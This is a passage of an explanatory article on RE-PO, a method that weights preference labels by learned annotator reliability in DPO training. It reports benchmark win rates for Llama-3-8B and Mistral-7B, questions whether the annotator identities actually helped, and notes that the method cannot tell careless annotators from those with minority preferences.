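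The evidence that this leads to better language models is less direct. On MultiPref, with 227 annotators, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. But the gains were similar or larger on UltraFeedback-based data, at 3.3 percentage points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral, even though that data had no annotator identities and RE-PO treated all labels as the work of one annotator. Testing whether the identities helped would require training on MultiPref both with and without them.

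With a single annotator, RE-PO reduces to the exact likelihood of a noisy label, with one flip rate that it learns during training. In the 80-prompt test from *PLC-DPO*, which had no annotator identities, RE-PO's win rate against clean-label DPO fell from 46.9% with 5% of labels flipped to 38.8% with 30% flipped.

RE-PO's reliabilities don't distinguish careless annotators from those whose tastes differ from the majority's. If most annotators like detailed answers, the model learns to favour detail, and RE-PO assigns a lower reliability to annotators who prefer short answers. Asking annotators to judge some pairs twice would help tell the two groups apart, because careless annotators contradict themselves more often than those who consistently prefer short answers.
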